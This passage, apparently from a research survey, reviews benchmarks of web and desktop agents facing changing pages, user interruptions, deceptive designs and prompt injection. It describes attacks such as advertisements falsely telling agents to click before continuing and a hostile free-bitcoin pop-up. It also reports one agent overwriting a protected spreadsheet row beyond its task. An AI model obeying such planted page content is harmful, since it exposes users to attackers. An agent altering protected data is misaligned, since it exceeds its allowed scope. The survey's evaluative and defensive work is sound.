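These results show that the errors are possible, but not how often they occur. The testers timed the changes to happen while the agent was thinking, and in the ticket test the next page didn't show the new price, so the agent had no second chance to notice it. Some real-site cases were also very strict. The agent had to report the current price of Bitcoin from a page that updates every few seconds, and it failed if the price had changed by the time it answered. Few users would mind a price ten seconds old unless they were about to trade on it.

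### Slow agents and outdated clicks

An agent that misses a moving target may need to think faster, or it may only need to aim again before clicking. *One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) separated these explanations by running the same tasks under different timing rules. The agent sees the screen change while it thinks in both the "Replay" and "Live" conditions, but its chance to respond can expire only in Live. One agent received the same screens at the same times in both conditions, yet succeeded in 96 percent of Replay runs and 29 percent of Live runs.

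In another test, Qwen3.8-27B had to click a moving balloon. When the balloon moved at 4 pixels per second or faster, the model always missed if the click went to the balloon's original position, but always hit if the harness moved the pending click to the balloon's latest position. The model took equally long in both cases, so its response time wasn't the problem for this task. The same change raised the success rate of a smaller model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, from 0 to 69 percent.

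Speed does matter when a chance to act disappears. Chen and Wang also built a controller that makes fewer model calls and keeps a shorter history of steps. With the 27-billion-parameter model, it cut the median response time by 85.5 percent compared with Agent S3, an existing agent. With a deadline of eight seconds, it succeeded every time and Agent S3 never did. The tasks are very simple and the testers chose the speeds and deadlines, so these percentages are not estimates for ordinary websites. But they do show that benchmarks whose pages wait for the agent are biased toward slow, careful agents, which get full credit for answers that would arrive too late in use.

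### Checking the page again

In tests by Jiang and colleagues, warning the agent about changing pages didn't help, but adding a program that monitors the page did. The program records changes to the page's content and layout while the model generates its next action, and checks that record just before the action is carried out. If anything relevant has changed, it cancels the action and alerts the user. They added this check to a sample agent from OpenAI and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. Every case produced an error in at least one run without the check, and none did with it.

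The check shortens the period in which an unnoticed change can do harm from about 10 seconds to 0.13 seconds. On a page that makes one relevant change a minute, at random moments, the chance of a change falling in that period would drop from about 15 percent to 0.2 percent. The check adds less than 0.05 seconds per step.

However, this test counts a cancelled action as a success, even if the task remains unfinished. On a page with a price that updates every few seconds, an agent that takes ten seconds to choose an action might have every action cancelled. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes, such as a new advertisement, can cause unnecessary alerts. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) describes the same problem for agents that control a whole desktop. Comparing full screenshots before each click catches large overlays but also reacts to small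 animations, while comparing only the area around the click misses changes elsewhere.

Chen and Wang handle some of these cases by updating the action instead of cancelling it. If a button has moved, their controller moves the click, and if a login code has changed, it types the new one. It returns the decision to the model only when the intended action no longer makes sense. The model would have to reconsider the $700 ticket, and the price could change again while it did so.

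To close the remaining gap, the browser would have to check and act in a single step. Jiang and colleagues propose that the agent send a click together with a condition, such as the identity of the button or certain details of the page, and that the browser click only if the condition still holds. Browsers don't yet offer this to agents.

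## Experiments that interrupt the agent

The user can also change something while the agent is working. In the London booking, the user might want the agent's best answer at once, ask it to hurry, or correct the dates. The user might also call the whole thing off when the payment form is half complete. These events need different responses, so it helps to name them separately:

- In a hard interruption, the user stops the model's work and wants an answer immediately, based on whatever it has found so far.
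- In a soft interruption, the user asks the model to hurry but lets it finish.
- In an update interruption, the user adds, corrects or withdraws a requirement.
- In a cancellation, the user no longer wants the task done, although some of the agent's actions may already have taken effect.

Four studies from 2026 test how models respond to all of these events except cancellation. Only usage records can show how often users cause them.

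### Interrupting a model's reasoning

*Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment on stopping and hurrying a model, though it didn't test agents. It tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The models had no tools and worked on one mathematics or programming problem at a time. A user might well want to interrupt them, since OpenAI's GPT-OSS took more than six minutes on average to work through a programming problem.

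The team first let a model finish a problem and measured the length of its reasoning. It then cut the reasoning at a fraction $X$ of that length, between 10 and 90 percent, inserted a message and let the model continue. The main measure is

$$A(X)=\Pr[a'=a^*\mid X],$$

where $a'$ is the answer after the interruption and $a^*$ is the correct one. If a model makes steady progress, $A(X)$ should rise with $X$, because a later cut leaves it more finished work to draw on.

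In a hard interruption, the inserted text closes the reasoning, so the model has to answer. Accuracy mostly rose with $X$. After an early cut on difficult problems, however, the models sometimes carried on reasoning inside the answer, making it up to ten times as long as usual. Wu and colleagues call this reasoning leakage. A user who had asked for an immediate answer would have to wait for the extra reasoning. Making a model start its answer with program code didn't help much, since it could reason in the code's comments. One model used them to try out several theories, with remarks such as "So I'm stuck again".

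For a soft interruption, the team told the model that the user wanted an answer as soon as possible but let it continue reasoning. On easy problems, the models did about as well as usual. On competition mathematics and harder programming problems, some of them stopped reasoning almost immediately, and accuracy fell by up to 30 percent. The team calls this panic, which they define as a model ending its reasoning after using less than 1 percent of the space it has left.

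In one case, GPT-OSS had already calculated that 115 of the 210 possible lottery draws win a prize. Only one of those wins the grand prize, so the correct answer was 1 in 115. After the request to hurry, it answered 1 in 105.

Models panicked most often when the request to hurry came early. On competition mathematics, GPT-OSS-20B panicked in 30.5 percent of runs when the request came 30 percent of the way through, and in 4.6 percent when it came at 90 percent. The larger GPT-OSS-120B panicked more often than the 20B model. When the request came at 90 percent, some models wrote more than they would have without it, because they spent extra words considering it.

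### Models that doubt a correction

To test updates, Wu and colleagues altered each problem and then sent a correction that restored the original. In one altered programming problem, a jury awards scores from 0 to $y$, and the correction changes the minimum score to 1. Accuracy was up to 60 percent lower than when the models had the correct problem from the start, and it dropped most when the correction came late. Without the correction, the models almost never gave the original answer, so they weren't simply remembering it.

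The most common failure was self-doubt, in which the model registered the correction but treated it as possibly wrong, and often went back to its old reasoning. This happened even though the model had been instructed to expect updates from the user and use them. Wu and colleagues attribute roughly 80 percent of the errors after an update to self-doubt, although GPT-OSS showed little of it. They used GPT-5 to label the errors, and its labels matched human judgement on 88 percent of a sample of 50.

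A short text placed after the correction and written in the model's voice removed the problem on the two easier sets of mathematics problems. It included the words "I have verified that the update is provided by the user", and a reworded version worked about as well. On competition mathematics and programming, the text recovered only part of the loss, perhaps because the model still had to find and redo every step that relied on the old information.

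The drop of up to 60 percent probably overstates the problem for a well-designed product. The team placed the correction inside the model's own reasoning, where user messages don't normally appear. When the team closed the reasoning and sent the correction as an ordinary user message, the models did better than with the bare insertion, though slightly worse than with the added text. Some of the self-doubt may therefore come from the message's unusual placement.

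Some doubt about updates is also useful, because a browsing agent reads pages written by strangers, and a page could contain text made to look like an update from the user. A note confirming that an update came from the user is safe only if the harness adds it, because the harness can identify the message's source.

Continuing after an update usually took less reasoning than starting again. If a correction arrives 90 percent of the way through, a restart brings the total to about 190 percent of the original reasoning. On programming problems with the added text, GPT-OSS never needed more than 110 percent, and its accuracy stayed about the same however late the correction came. A late update therefore need not require much more reasoning, at least for a model that accepts it.

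Wu and colleagues couldn't run the same test on closed models because it requires reading the model's reasoning as it is written and inserting text before the model continues. The companies that sell access to these models don't offer that control. Instead, the team switched off GPT-5.4-Mini's internal reasoning and asked it to write its thoughts in the visible answer. All three failures appeared, so they aren't confined to open-weight models. But the model performed far below its usual level in this mode, so the result is weak evidence of how often it would fail in normal use.

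### A changed request during a web task

An agent is easier to interrupt because it works in steps. Between two actions, the harness can add a user's message to the next observation without changing the model's reasoning, so testers can use closed models too. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models this way on 165 tasks from WebArena.

The InterruptBench benchmark splits each task into an altered first request and a later message. The message can be an addition, which supplies a missing detail; a revision, which corrects a wrong one; or a retraction, which drops an unwanted condition. Together, the request and the message mean the same as the original task, so WebArena's existing checks still apply. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the requests and messages, and the researchers reviewed them by hand.

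In one task, the user asks the agent to compare the walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University. The agent has entered a starting point in central Pittsburgh and requested directions when the user adds that the trip starts at Randyland. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the form and reported the times for the wrong trip. In the successful run, it changed the starting point and calculated both routes again. The agent had to accept the user's update and find everything on the page that still reflected the old request.

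To decide when to interrupt, Zou and colleagues first ran the altered request to the end and counted the actions. They then replayed the run up to 60 percent of that count, inserted the message and let the agent continue. If task $i$ needs $\tau_i$ further actions to succeed, the success rate within $k$ actions is

$$\text{SR}(k)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\tau_i\leq k],$$

which is simply the share of the $N$ tasks that the agent completes within that many actions. After an addition, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 50 percent of tasks within ten actions and 55 percent within 30. The other models also had most of their successes in the first ten actions, so a larger allowance of steps would probably have helped little.

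The next table gives the final success rates with the message and, in brackets, without it, calculated from the task counts that Zou and colleagues published. The paper's captions for revisions and retractions swap two of the outcome labels, so the table uses the interpretation that matches the paper's graphs.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (13%) | 54% (2%) | 52% (30%) |
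| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% (13%) | 41% (4%) | 39% (26%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% (8%) | 37% (5%) | 38% (18%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% (12%) | 26% (2%) | 30% (16%) |
| Qwen3 | 27% (8%) | 26% (1%) | 28% (20%) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% (8%) | 18% (2%) | 19% (13%) |

The figures in brackets come from runs in which nobody sent the agent the missing information, but the checker still required the answer to the full request. An agent that is never told about Randyland can hardly report the right times except by luck, so Zou and colleagues call these runs a lower bound.

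A cleaner test would compare three success rates: $s_{\text{full}}$ when the agent has the whole request from the start, $s_{\text{late}}$ when part of it arrives midway, and $s_{\text{never}}$ when that part never arrives. Two differences matter:

$$s_{\text{late}}-s_{\text{never}}\quad\text{and}\quad s_{\text{full}}-s_{\text{late}}.$$

The difference between $s_{\text{late}}$ and $s_{\text{never}}$ shows how much use the agent makes of the message. For Opus it is 42 points on additions. The difference between $s_{\text{full}}$ and $s_{\text{late}}$ is the loss from learning something late, but Zou and colleagues don't report a run with the full request, so this loss can't be calculated. If Opus would have completed 60 percent of the tasks with the full request, the interruption lowered its score by five points; if 80 percent, by 25. The missing run would be simple to add, because the full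 requests are the original tasks. Wu and colleagues included all three conditions, so their experiment can show a loss from late information.

Another weakness of the retractions is that Opus completed 30 percent of these tasks without the user's message, which was supposed to be essential to the right answer. Many of the extra conditions evidently didn't rule out the correct result, so an agent could ignore the user's change of mind and still succeed.

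### Later messages and repeated messages

Zou and colleagues also varied when the message arrived, which might have shown indirectly how much harm a delay does. They conclude that the strongest model did better with later interruptions and that weaker models did worse. The evidence for the weaker models is poor. The results for Haiku and DeepSeek are identical on every website at three of the four interruption positions, which is almost certainly a copying error. The results for Mistral and Qwen3 are also identical at one position.

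Among the models with no repeated figures, Opus scored 47 percent when the message came 20 percent of the way through a task and 57 percent when it came 80 percent of the way through, while Sonnet's score fell from 47 to 42 percent. With 165 tasks, a five-point gap could easily be chance. InterruptBench therefore gives little support to the idea that agents generally cope worse with late updates, although the mathematics and programming tests do support it. The results may differ because a browsing agent can look at the page again after a message, whereas a reasoning model has to rework its own earlier steps.

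In a test with several messages, the first request contains three faults, and each message fixes one of them. Opus completed 5 percent of tasks with no messages, 21 percent with one, 36 percent with two and 42 percent with all three. The rise is unsurprising, since the agent doesn't have the whole request until the last message. Opus did better, at 52 to 55 percent, in the test where a single message completed the request. DeepSeek also did worse with three messages, at 21 percent compared with 26 to 30, while Sonnet and Haiku did about equally well either way. The starting requests differ between the two tests, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that correcting an agent bit by bit can lower its success rate by several percentage points compared with doing it in one message.

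Additions changed the average number of actions by less than one, but some models wrote much more. Compared with runs without the message, Haiku produced 44 percent more tokens (the pieces of text that models write and companies charge for), Sonnet 22 percent more and Opus 8 percent more. These increases include the extra work the message requested as well as any effect of the interruption itself. After revisions, however, Opus used 28 percent fewer tokens. A correction can save effort because an agent with a wrong request may spend many steps looking for something that doesn't exist.

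### Messages that arrive during long tasks

InterruptBench's harness gives the message directly to the model, whereas in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), XLANG Lab's successor to its OSWorld benchmark, the agent has to find the message itself. OSWorld 2.0's 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes for tasks in the original. The agent works on a full desktop with 31 self-hosted websites, including imitations of email, banking and team-chat services. In ten of the tasks, new emails or chat messages arrive while the agent is working.

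In one experiment, the agent fills in purchase orders according to rules that a manager has posted in a team chat. While the agent reads requests from staff, the manager grants an exception for a camera. Later, the manager raises the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and names a different approved supplier. Each message appears as a small notification in the corner of the screen. The agent has to notice it, open the chat and work out which completed rows are now wrong.

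Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet in order but missed a late approval for a Salesforce purchase. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying code and overwrote a protected row. That mistake was unrelated to the new messages, but it would lower the score on a task meant to test how agents handle them.

The best system in the paper, Claude Opus 4.8 with several tool calls per step, completed 20.6 percent of the 108 tasks. Its average partial score, which gives credit for each checkpoint passed, was 54.8 percent. Newer models have come out since then, and Epoch AI tracks the public leaderboard by the stricter measure, which counts a task only if every checkpoint passes. A higher score there wouldn't necessarily mean that agents had become better at handling new messages, because an agent could fail all ten tasks that have them and still complete 91 percent of the benchmark.

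The results by type of task give a mixed picture:

| Model | Completed, all tasks | Completed, tasks with new messages | Partial score, all tasks | Partial score, tasks with new messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.9% | 30% | 49.1% | 45.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 30% | 49.5% | 46.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 10% | 41.5% | 22.0% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 0% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 0% | 21.5% | 16.3% |

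XLANG Lab lists changing environments among the agents' main weaknesses, and all five partial scores are lower on these tasks. But the two strongest models in the table completed a larger share of them than of the whole benchmark. Both results are tentative because there are only ten such tasks, so a 30 percent completion rate means just three. An agent with a 14 percent chance on each task would complete three or more of the ten about 15 percent of the time. Partial scores are also imprecise here, since an agent that ignores every correction can still earn credit for the rows that the corrections don't affect.

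Task length has a clearer effect. Opus 4.7 completed 20 percent of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, 5 percent of those that take between 137 and 163 minutes, and none of the 17 that take longer. GPT-5.5's completion rate fell from 24 percent to zero over the same range. The ten tasks with new messages could therefore make the messages look less harmful than they are if those tasks are shorter than average, or more harmful if they are longer.

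The published tables break the results down by length and by type of difficulty, but not by both together. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* page lists results for individual tasks as released, so someone could compare tasks of similar length with and without new messages. But with only ten such tasks, the comparison could detect only a very large effect. Running the purchase-order task twice would be more informative, with the manager's corrections already in the chat at the start of one run and arriving midway through the other. The length would be the same, so the difference in success would measure how much getting information late hurts performance, which InterruptBench doesn't measure either.

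### Interruptions that should change nothing

People interrupt more freely in speech than in writing, and they don't always want the agent to do anything differently. *IHBench* (Salimi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests how voice agents continue after a user interrupts. The benchmark has 428 interruptions in simulated customer-service conversations, and the team tested 27 configurations of models that take audio input. The six types of interruption are helpful details, impatience, corrections, changes of topic, objections, and fillers such as "mm-hm".

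After a filler, the agent should pick up the sentence where it left off. The GPT models did so in only 7 to 31 percent of cases, the Gemini 2.5 models in 62 to 68 percent, and the newer Gemini 3 models in only 13 to 32 percent. In one example of a bad response, the agent restarts its sentence and jumps to another part of the procedure. Tests that use only meaningful updates would miss this failure, and might even favour an agent that treats every sound from the user as a new instruction.

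Salimi and colleagues score progress on the task separately from proper recovery after the interruption. For example, an agent might accept a corrected email address but forget that it was about to send a summary. GPT Realtime 2 had the best progress score. Language-model judges preferred its replies to GPT-4o Audio's in 73 percent of cases, but it met all the recovery criteria in only 62 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best recovery score, at 70 percent, but scored lower than GPT Realtime 2 on progress. The judges assess only the agent's next reply, so these results don't show whether the user eventually got what they wanted.

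### Cancelling a half-finished task

None of these experiments tests what happens when a user cancels a task. Wu and colleagues stop a model's reasoning but still expect an answer, and Zou and colleagues use only messages that help the agent finish. The new messages in *OSWorld 2.0* change the rules of a task without ending it. The user does not withdraw the request altogether in any of the six interruptions in *IHBench*.

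The harness can easily stop an agent by blocking further actions, but deciding what to do about the actions it has already taken is harder. Suppose the user calls off the London trip after the agent has made the reservation but before it has written to the landlord. The agent could cancel the reservation, leave it in place or ask the user, and the best choice depends partly on whether cancelling is free. If the user's message arrives while the payment is going through, the agent may not know whether the payment succeeded, as with a lost reply.

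Results on hard interruptions are a poor guide to how agents handle cancellations. A model interrupted during a mathematics problem can stop at once and give its best guess because it has nothing to undo. But an agent may already have booked a room that the user no longer wants, and stopping at once would leave the booking in place. Training on the existing tests could make agents worse at handling cancellations, since all of the tests give credit for continuing the task.

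Parts of a suitable test already exist. XLANG Lab checks some tasks for side effects such as damaged documents and programs left running. Testers who cancelled a task midway could use those checks to find a damaged file, and REAL's comparison of stored data to find a leftover reservation. They would also need to check whether the agent had told the user about these problems.

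## Experiments with advertisements and pop-ups

While an agent books the London stay, the site may show an advertisement for car hire, add travel insurance unless the visitor unticks a box, or display text that a stranger wrote to redirect the agent. Each does a different kind of damage, so testers need to measure them separately.

Ordinary advertisements and cookie notices mainly slow an agent down, which testers can measure by comparing its steps and success with and without them. Deceptive designs, often called dark patterns, lead visitors to choices they didn't intend, such as buying insurance, so testers have to check what the agent chose as well as whether it finished. Hostile content is meant to take control of the agent, usually through a prompt injection, which is text that the agent reads during a task and mistakes for an instruction. Tests of hostile content should measure harm,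 such as a leaked password or a payment to the attacker.

*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) distinguishes dark patterns from advertising, which law and convention forbid from deceiving people, and from outside threats such as phishing. These boundaries are less clear in practice. A cookie notice with equally clear buttons for accepting and refusing only causes a delay, but *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which removing the opt-out button raised consent by more than 20 percentage points. An advertisement can also be an outside threat, because attackers can buy advertisements.

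### Ordinary advertisements

Some of the clearest evidence on harmless advertisements comes from *AdInject* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks that also showed agents a plain coffee advertisement on copied websites as a comparison. Agents running on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 never clicked it. The GPT-4o agent completed 46 percent of tasks with the advertisement and 45 percent without it, while the Claude agent completed 37 percent with it and 33 percent without it. The advertisement added half a step on average for the GPT-4o agent and no steps for the Claude agent. Kara and colleagues found that agents typically cope with pop-ups that have a close button, but gave no figures.

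This is reassuring, but it covers only one static advertisement at a time. A real news page may carry several, and some load late, like the one on the Forbes home page that received a misplaced click. Measuring how much these advertisements hurt performance would require running the same tasks on the same pages with and without them.

### Deceptive designs on live sites

SusBench has 313 tasks on 55 real shopping, travel, food and media sites. A browser extension adds one deceptive design to a page that the agent has to pass through, then records whether the agent avoided it. The benchmark includes 123 such designs of nine types, which a language model coded and a person checked. It excludes sites where a CAPTCHA stopped the agents.

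They also gave 10 to 20 tasks each to 29 people, who thought they were in a study of online shopping. Afterwards, 25 of them said they believed the designs came from the websites. The people avoided 67.5 percent of the designs, and the five agents avoided between 62.4 and 68.3 percent. The next table shows the share avoided for the five types that caused the most trouble. Browser Use is a harness that gives the model a screenshot and a list of elements from the page's code. The OpenAI and Anthropic agents saw only screenshots.

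| Design | People | Browser Use, GPT-5 | Browser Use, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Browser Use, Claude Sonnet 4 | OpenAI agent | Anthropic agent, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up advertisement | 86% | 100% | 97% | 93% | 66% | 66% |
| Disguised advertisement | 60% | 69% | 45% | 47% | 84% | 84% |
| Confusing wording | 47% | 43% | 51% | 52% | 44% | 34% |
| Preselected option | 44% | 37% | 13% | 33% | 24% | 19% |
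| Hidden information | 18% | 9% | 8% | 9% | 15% | 9% |

People and agents both resisted open pressure well. They nearly always ignored an oversized button for the unwanted choice, and usually ignored guilt-inducing wording and fake claims of popularity. Both did much worse when they had to notice and undo something, such as a pre-ticked box. The very low figures for hidden information partly reflect the scoring, which counts visitors as misled if they never open a link, such as one that discloses an extra fee. Someone who wanted that exact product at any price would lose nothing by skipping the link.

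The avoidance rate also leaves out some failures. One agent might keep reloading a page with a pop-up until it ran out of attempts. Guo and colleagues excluded such runs because the agent had neither accepted nor avoided the design, although a user would have got nothing done. OpenAI's agent often asked for confirmation, and the testers may have made it look worse by having GPT-5-mini approve every request. A real user might have noticed the unwanted subscription at that point and refused it.

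### Why screenshots help with one trick and page code with another

Agents with access to the page's code did better on pop-up advertisements, while screenshot-only agents did better on disguised ones, beating Browser Use running on Gemini or Claude by almost 40 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 was tested in both groups and showed the same pattern. With Browser Use, it avoided 93 percent of pop-ups and 47 percent of disguised advertisements. With screenshots alone, it avoided 66 percent of pop-ups and 84 percent of disguised advertisements.

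Guo and colleagues looked for an explanation in the recorded runs and found that the pop-ups that caught people and screenshot-only agents mostly had a close button that was hard to see. On the delivery site ups.com, for example, the button was faint and in the corner. The button was still an element in the page's code, so Browser Use listed it and drew a box around it in the screenshot, which made it as easy for the model to find as any other button.

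The same boxes caused trouble on the Starbucks site, where the researchers had placed a fake checkout button near the real one, with the word "Advertisement" in small print above it. Browser Use drew its box around the button and left the label outside, so the model saw what looked like a normal checkout button. An agent looking at the whole image of the page had a better chance of connecting the label with the button. Code helps agents find controls that are hard to see, but it can mislead them when a control's meaning depends on what is next to it.

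This explanation is plausible but not proven. Each agent faced only about 30 designs of each type. After correction for multiple comparisons, no difference between two agents on a single type was statistically significant, although the overall pattern of differences was. The two Claude agents also differed in their instructions and software as well as their input. A harness that included nearby text in each box would test the explanation directly and might also be a simple fix.

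### Why DECEPTICON found agents so much worse than people

Cuvin and colleagues tested deceptive designs using 700 tasks, 600 on generated websites and 100 on saved copies of real ones. On the generated sites, the designs worked on agents in 60 to 79 percent of attempts and on people in 31 percent. People did about as well as in SusBench, where 32.5 percent of the designs worked on them, but agents did far worse than they did there.

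The deceptive design clearly caused the failures. Each generated task also had a clean version, on which every agent succeeded at least 98.7 percent of the time. With the deceptive design, success fell to between 20 and 37 percent. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) similarly pairs misleading charts with clean ones, keeping the workflow, available actions and scoring the same.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from how much the instructions left open. When the user leaves the choice to the agent, a misleading message can look like evidence about what to choose. In SusBench, agents ignored about 93 percent of fake popularity claims, whereas in *DECEPTICON* such claims worked in 60 to 94 percent of attempts. A typical SusBench example promotes a free trial that the user never asked for, so an agent with a clear shopping list can ignore it. In one *DECEPTICON* task, the user asks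 for "the best Air Fryer" and a pop-up urges the visitor to buy model B before it disappears. Gemini 2.5 Flash closed the pop-up, but later reasoned that the promotion might be a clue to a good product, and bought model B.

Input format mattered less here. An agent that clicked at screen coordinates fell for 68 percent of the designs, compared with an average of 75 percent for four agents that used numbered elements. But the first agent ran on a different model in a different harness, so this result doesn't contradict the SusBench explanation. Averaging over all design types could also hide opposite effects of input format on pop-ups and disguised buttons.

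Cuvin and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more susceptible to deceptive designs. As the Qwen2.5-VL model grew from 3 to 72 billion parameters, the share of attempts in which the deceptive design worked rose from 38.5 to 73.7 percent, but the share in which the model completed its task also rose, from 11.7 to 38.6 percent. The small model must have neither fallen for the design nor completed the task in about half of its attempts. In many of those, it may never have reached the point where the design could work, so its lower rate may not show that it was better at resisting deception.

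The same problem appears in *Don't Click That* (Zhang, Hua and colleagues, 2026), which tested small open models. Qwen3-VL-4B clicked a deceptive element in only 2 percent of tasks, but it completed just 6.5 percent. UI-TARS-1.5-7B clicked one in 23.5 percent and completed 43.5 percent. A ranking based only on deceptive clicks would place Qwen3-VL-4B above UI-TARS-1.5-7B, even though it completed far fewer tasks.

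Zhang and colleagues then added a second model to judge each click before the harness carried it out. With a small judge, UI-TARS made no deceptive clicks, but its success rate fell to 35.5 percent. With a larger judge, it made deceptive clicks in 1.5 percent of tasks and completed 58 percent. The exact figures are uncertain because the paper states a limit of three steps per task but reports averages of up to 29. Still, a judge that rejects too many clicks can harm the user more than the deception would have. Cuvin and colleagues got a clearer improvement by using a model to point out deceptive elements to the agent, which raised average success from 23.4 to 58.3 percent.

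### A pop-up that no agent dismissed

Kara and colleagues used the WAREX proxy to add a hostile pop-up to all 112 REAL tasks. It promised free bitcoin and had a large green button that led to an unrelated prank website. The three models, none of them recent, almost always clicked:

| Model | Clicked the button | Reported the task infeasible at once | Reported it infeasible later |
|---|---|---|---|
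| GPT-4o | 109 (97.3%) | 3 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 97 (86.6%) | 15 | 79 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 110 (98.2%) | 2 | 60 |

It matters a great deal whether the agent could have closed the pop-up and carried on, and it probably could not. The paper doesn't state this directly, but it contrasts this pop-up with safe ones that have a close button, and it says the preferred response is to report the task as infeasible. For each model, the clicks and immediate reports also add up to exactly 112, so no agent in the 336 runs got past the pop-up without clicking. That would be surprising if the pop-up had an ordinary close button, since agents handle those well.

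If the pop-up had no close button, the experiment measured how often an agent accepts a suspicious offer when the alternative is to give up. That rate is useful because an agent that won't abandon a task is easy to trap, but it doesn't show that a scam pop-up with a visible close button would fool these models 97 percent of the time. A better test would include both versions and a third in which reloading the page removes the pop-up.

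The last column also shows that many agents eventually realised something was wrong. GPT-4o reported failure in 88 runs after clicking. Other runs went worse, and in one an agent typed "laptop" into the prank site's search bar as if it were still in the shop. The paper gives no success rate for this test and doesn't measure whether any agent gave away information, so the click rate can't be used to calculate how often harm occurred.

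### An attacker who controls only the advertisement

Wang and colleagues gave their attacker much less power than earlier studies had. The attacker buys advertising space and supplies text, pictures and a link, but can't run code on the page and doesn't know which agent will visit or what the user's task is. The advertisement claimed, in general terms, that the agent had to click it before continuing.

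The team tested this on 72 tasks from VisualWebArena, a WebArena-related benchmark whose tasks involve images, and on 43 browser tasks from OSWorld. On VisualWebArena, the basic GPT-4o agent clicked in 73 to 94 percent of runs, depending on its input, and the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 agents clicked in 31 to 67 percent. On OSWorld, GPT-4o clicked in 78 to 96 percent and the specialised model UI-TARS-1.5-7B in only 22 to 24 percent. No agent clicked the coffee advertisement, so the false claim evidently caused the clicks.

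GPT-4o also clicked larger advertisements more often. With numbered elements as input, it clicked 94 percent of the time when the advertisement filled 8 percent of the screen and 38 percent when it filled half that area. General warnings about distractions or advertisements left the click rate above 92 percent. A warning about this specific trick, placed next to the user's goal, lowered it to 57 percent, but a defender would rarely know the wording in advance.

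The team served the advertisements from its own mock server. The results therefore show what agents do when these advertisements appear, but not how often a real advertising network would accept them.

### Why a click is not the same as a failed task

The mock server inserted a real element into each page. Wang and colleagues point out that an earlier pop-up test changed only the agent's observation, not the page in the browser. An agent that reads the accessibility tree may therefore miss a pop-up that appears only in the screenshot. If the agent does click the pop-up, nothing responds and the test has to stop, which is Kara and colleagues' main objection to the method. With a real element, the agent can close the pop-up, follow its link, go back and finish the task, and the testers can observe each step.

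The AdInject results show why that matters. The GPT-4o agent with both a screenshot and an accessibility tree clicked in 93.5 percent of runs, yet it completed 45.8 percent of tasks, about as many as without the advertisement. For any two events, the share of runs in which both occur is at least the sum of their rates minus one:

$$\Pr(\text{click and success})\ \ge\ 0.935+0.458-1=0.393.$$

So in at least 39 percent of all runs, the agent clicked the hostile advertisement and still completed the user's task. Wang and colleagues count the click as a successful attack because the attacker controls the page that opens next. This fairly measures exposure, but they didn't test what the attacker could achieve on that page.

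Someone can complete a task and still be harmed along the way. In *DECEPTICON*, people reached the right result in 81 percent of attempts and triggered the deceptive design in 31 percent, so both happened in at least 12 percent of attempts. For example, someone who orders the right flowers along with an unwanted vase has completed the task but lost money. Testers need to record the click, the outcome of the task and any harm separately.

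### Newer agents and hostile pages

Current models resist prompt injection much better than those in the 2025 experiments. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic published results from 129 browser environments that the models had not seen in training. Professional testers wrote the attacks, the agent always saw them, and a program checked whether each one succeeded. Each environment allowed ten attempts. The figures below are for models with extended thinking on.

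| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Environments breached, no safeguards | Environments breached, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.7% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

The safeguards are probes that inspect incoming content for planted instructions and a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. They reduced the rate to almost nothing, even for the two models that were easy to attack without them. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test, but warns that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

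The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* slightly overstates the results. If a share $p$ of similar environments were open to attack, the chance of finding none in 129 would be $(1-p)^{129}$, which is still 5 percent when $p$ is 2.3 percent. Attackers will also look for methods that these testers didn't try, and Anthropic warns that fixed collections of known attacks give a false sense of security. The browser results don't include how often the agent finished the user's task, so we can't tell whether the safeguards also blocked legitimate actions.

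Anthropic's figures from different dates are hard to read as a trend. In an earlier test with 100 attempts per environment, Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0 percent of the time without safeguards and 1.4 percent of the time with improved safeguards. The 31.5 percent figure for the newer Opus 4.8 doesn't mean the model got worse, because the environments and attacks had changed. The drop from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is much better evidence of progress, because Anthropic ran the same test on both.

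Comparing companies is even harder. Of the four developers whose spring 2026 safety documents VentureBeat compared, only Anthropic had published a prompt injection result for browser agents. OpenAI's result covered connectors, which link a model to outside services, and Google had published none. Anthropic ran several companies' models on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan that covers coding, tool use and computer use. An attacker given 15 attempts had a 2.0 percent chance of succeeding at least once against Opus 5 and a 20.0 percent chance against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark mixes several kinds of agent, so these results are only indirect evidence about browsing.

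Progress against injected instructions may also not carry over to deceptive designs. A pre-ticked insurance box contains no instruction, so a probe that looks for injected instructions is unlikely to flag it. SusBench and *DECEPTICON* tested agents running on 2025 models, so both benchmarks would be worth repeating on current ones.

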